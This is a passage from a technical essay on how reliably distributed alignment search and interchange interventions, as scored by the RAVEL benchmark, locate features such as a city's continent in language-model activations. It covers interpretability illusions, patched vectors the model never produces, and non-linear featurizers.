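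A small example shows how this could happen. A hidden vector has three coordinates, (*c*, *u*, *d*). The model uses *c* for the continent, with 1 for Europe and −1 for Asia. *u* always equals *c*, but later layers ignore it. *d* is zero for every city, though a nonzero value would strongly affect later layers. The model answers "Asia" when *c* + 3*d* is negative. The table shows what happens to Paris, at (1, 1, 0), when a researcher replaces its component along different directions with the component from Tokyo, at (−1, −1, 0).

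| Direction replaced | *c* | *u* | *d* | *c* + 3*d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c* | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | Asia |
| *u* | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | Europe |
| *d* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Europe |
| Halfway between *u* and *d* | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | Asia |
| Halfway between *c* and *u* | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | Asia |

Patching along *u* or *d* alone has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between them works because it adds part of the difference between the cities along *u* to *d*. The coordinate that the model actually uses keeps its value for "Europe". Training with DAS would even favor this direction over *c*, since −2 makes the model more confident in "Asia" than −1 does.

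Testing on unfamiliar cities wouldn't reveal the problem, because *u* separates Asian from European cities in general. The isolation test wouldn't reveal it either, unless *d* also affected the language or another tested attribute. The feature could therefore get the highest possible cause and isolation scores.

Wu and colleagues (2024) dispute these "interpretability illusion" arguments in a reply. One point in favor of DAS is that a direction can be good even if later layers ignore part of it. In the last row of the table, for example, the direction halfway between *c* and *u* includes the useless *u*, but it changes the answer through *c*. Finding an ignored part is therefore not enough to show that a result is spurious.

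In this example, a researcher can tell the good direction from the bad one by deleting the ignored part and repeating the swap. The good direction becomes *c* and still produces "Asia", while the bad one becomes *d* and has no effect. This check is harder to do in RAVEL, which replaces parts of the residual stream, because every later layer reads from that stream and few directions in it may be ignored completely. The problem should also be less likely there than inside a single layer, but a direction with a very weak effect could play the same role as *u*.

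The main threat here is to the cause score, since it counts the right answer however the model reaches it.

### Vectors the model never produces

Moving along a dormant direction always gives a vector outside the model's normal range, because natural inputs never vary in that direction. Grant and colleagues show that such departures are common even without dormant directions. Suppose the natural vectors fill a disk of radius *r*, with one vector at its right edge, (*r*, 0), and another at its top edge, (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disk at a distance of √2 *r* from the center. They prove that swapping coordinates eventually produces a vector outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

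Grant and colleagues also measured how far altered vectors depart from natural ones in practice, for SAE reconstructions, Boundless DAS and a method that adds the average difference between two groups. They used the Earth Mover's Distance, which measures how far one cloud of points would have to move to match another. In all three cases, the altered vectors were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural vectors were from each other. The researchers stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

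Some departures from natural activations are harmless. If later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign, an unusual magnitude has no effect. Other departures make the model compute something it never computes on real input. Grant and colleagues built a small network that uses three internal units to tell class A from class B. Natural members of A activate unit 1 or unit 2, and no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to the vector for one member of B changes the network's answer to A, but only by activating unit 3. When they moved the altered vector to the nearest mixture of natural A vectors, the network's answer no longer changed.

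In the same network, an altered vector can look safe in one setting and fail in another. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a context value and a third possible answer, C. With a low context value, the altered vector gives A, as intended. With a somewhat higher value, it gives C, which that context wouldn't normally lead to.

RAVEL's isolation prompts partly guard against such failures because they test the same altered vector on several questions. But they only detect changes in the listed attributes, so a continent feature that also changed a city's population, which isn't listed, would keep its isolation score. An easier check, such as whether two features are correlated, can't replace these prompts. *From Isolation to Entanglement* reports that correlational measures of disentanglement generally don't establish that features are independent when a researcher steers with them.

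Unnatural vectors can also make the isolation score too low. Even a perfect continent swap produces a representation of a French city in Asia. If the model then answers "Japanese" for Paris, the feature may still isolate continent, and the error may come from how the model processes an impossible combination of attributes.

### Keeping altered vectors close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues propose adding a second term to the loss that trains DAS:

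$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

Here *ĥ* is the altered vector. The target *h*_CL, called a counterfactual latent vector, is the average of natural vectors that have the values the swap should produce. The new term is small when *ĥ* is near this average and points in the same direction, and *ε* sets the term's weight.

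They tested it on Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter language model. With small values of *ε*, the altered vectors moved closer to the natural ones and interchange intervention accuracy stayed the same. On synthetic data with ten classes, they used a version that applies the term to each variable's subspace separately and drops the usual DAS loss. The distance between altered and natural vectors fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was above 99% with either loss. The new version also worked better when they trained the directions on one group of classes and tested them on another. There, a larger distance in training was associated with lower accuracy on the other group and explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

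The version that Grant and colleagues used on the language model would be hard to apply to RAVEL, because changing Paris's continent to Asia and nothing else would require the average vector of French cities in Asia, which don't exist. The version for separate subspaces avoids this problem because it could take the continent part from Asian cities and the country part from French ones. But they have tested that version only on synthetic data, and no natural input would produce that combination of parts. They also note that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

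Unnatural vectors can raise the cause score through a hidden pathway, and they can either raise or lower the isolation score.

### Featurizers with no limit on flexibility

Everything so far assumes a fairly simple featurizer, usually a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the featurizer, interchange interventions can match any network to any account of how it solves a task. The theorem makes five assumptions:

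- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- no two inputs produce the same hidden vector at any layer;
- at every layer, some hidden vector leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps in the account;
- the network solves the task.

The result is possible because a flexible enough featurizer can do the computation that the account attributes to the network. If every input produces a distinct hidden vector, the vector contains all the information about the input. The featurizer can compute from it what the account predicts after a swap, then convert back to a hidden vector that makes the network give that answer.

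The experiments go beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task. In one task, a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The account of this task contains a variable for the order in which the names recur. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. A non-linear featurizer reached near-perfect interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights at every size.

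Flexible featurizers can also remove evidence about where a variable is located. Geiger and colleagues introduced DAS using the task of judging whether two pairs of objects match. On this task, a linear featurizer does much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but this difference disappears with a non-linear featurizer. MDAS is also linear, so this result adds to the doubt about whether Llama2-7B gradually separates a city's attributes across layers.

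### What held-out entities and isolation prompts rule out

The theorem guarantees that a suitable featurizer exists, but not that training will find one that works on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained and tested on different sets of names, accuracy on the new names was low. RAVEL's Entity split also tests on cities that weren't in the training set, so a featurizer that has memorized what to do with each city should score poorly on it. The Context split and the HyperDAS evaluation wouldn't reveal this memorization, because they test on cities seen in training.

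Testing on unfamiliar examples isn't a complete safeguard, though. The object-matching task uses random numbers as inputs, so its test examples are new, yet a non-linear featurizer still got more than 80% of them right on networks with random weights. It had apparently learned a general rule. The same could happen with a city's continent, which even a linear classifier can usually read from the vectors of unfamiliar cities. A flexible featurizer could read it too and then find some way to produce "Asia". Longitude would be harder to fake this way, because the classifier gets it wrong for most unfamiliar cities.

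The isolation test adds a different obstacle, because a single altered vector has to produce "Asia" for one prompt, "French" for another, and the right answers to four more questions. The theorem assumes that some vector leads to each output, not that one vector leads to six particular outputs under six prompts. But suitable vectors probably exist for many pairs of cities, since MDAS often changes one attribute without changing the others. A flexible featurizer trained on both requirements could learn to produce them.

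The most common protection against featurizers learning the task themselves is to allow only linear ones. As Pythia-410M learns the name task, the accuracy of a linear featurizer rises roughly along with the model's own, while a non-linear featurizer with eight layers has near-perfect accuracy from the start of training. But linear featurizers are sometimes more accurate than the model, so they may also learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues find the linear results intuitively more believable but say they can't justify this formally.

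*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for the restriction. It reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. Most searches have looked only for linear features, so the lack of known examples is weaker evidence than it seems. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly.

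A more direct check is to test the featurizer on something the model can't have learned. A researcher could assign each city an arbitrary "continent" and train the method to transfer it. If the method succeeds, it is flexible enough to create a feature that the model lacks, so its score on the real continent is weak evidence of where the model represents that variable. Research on probing classifiers uses similar controls, and Sutter and colleagues note that others have already applied one to causal methods. Without such a control, a very flexible featurizer can inflate both the cause score and the isolation score, because it can be trained to raise both.
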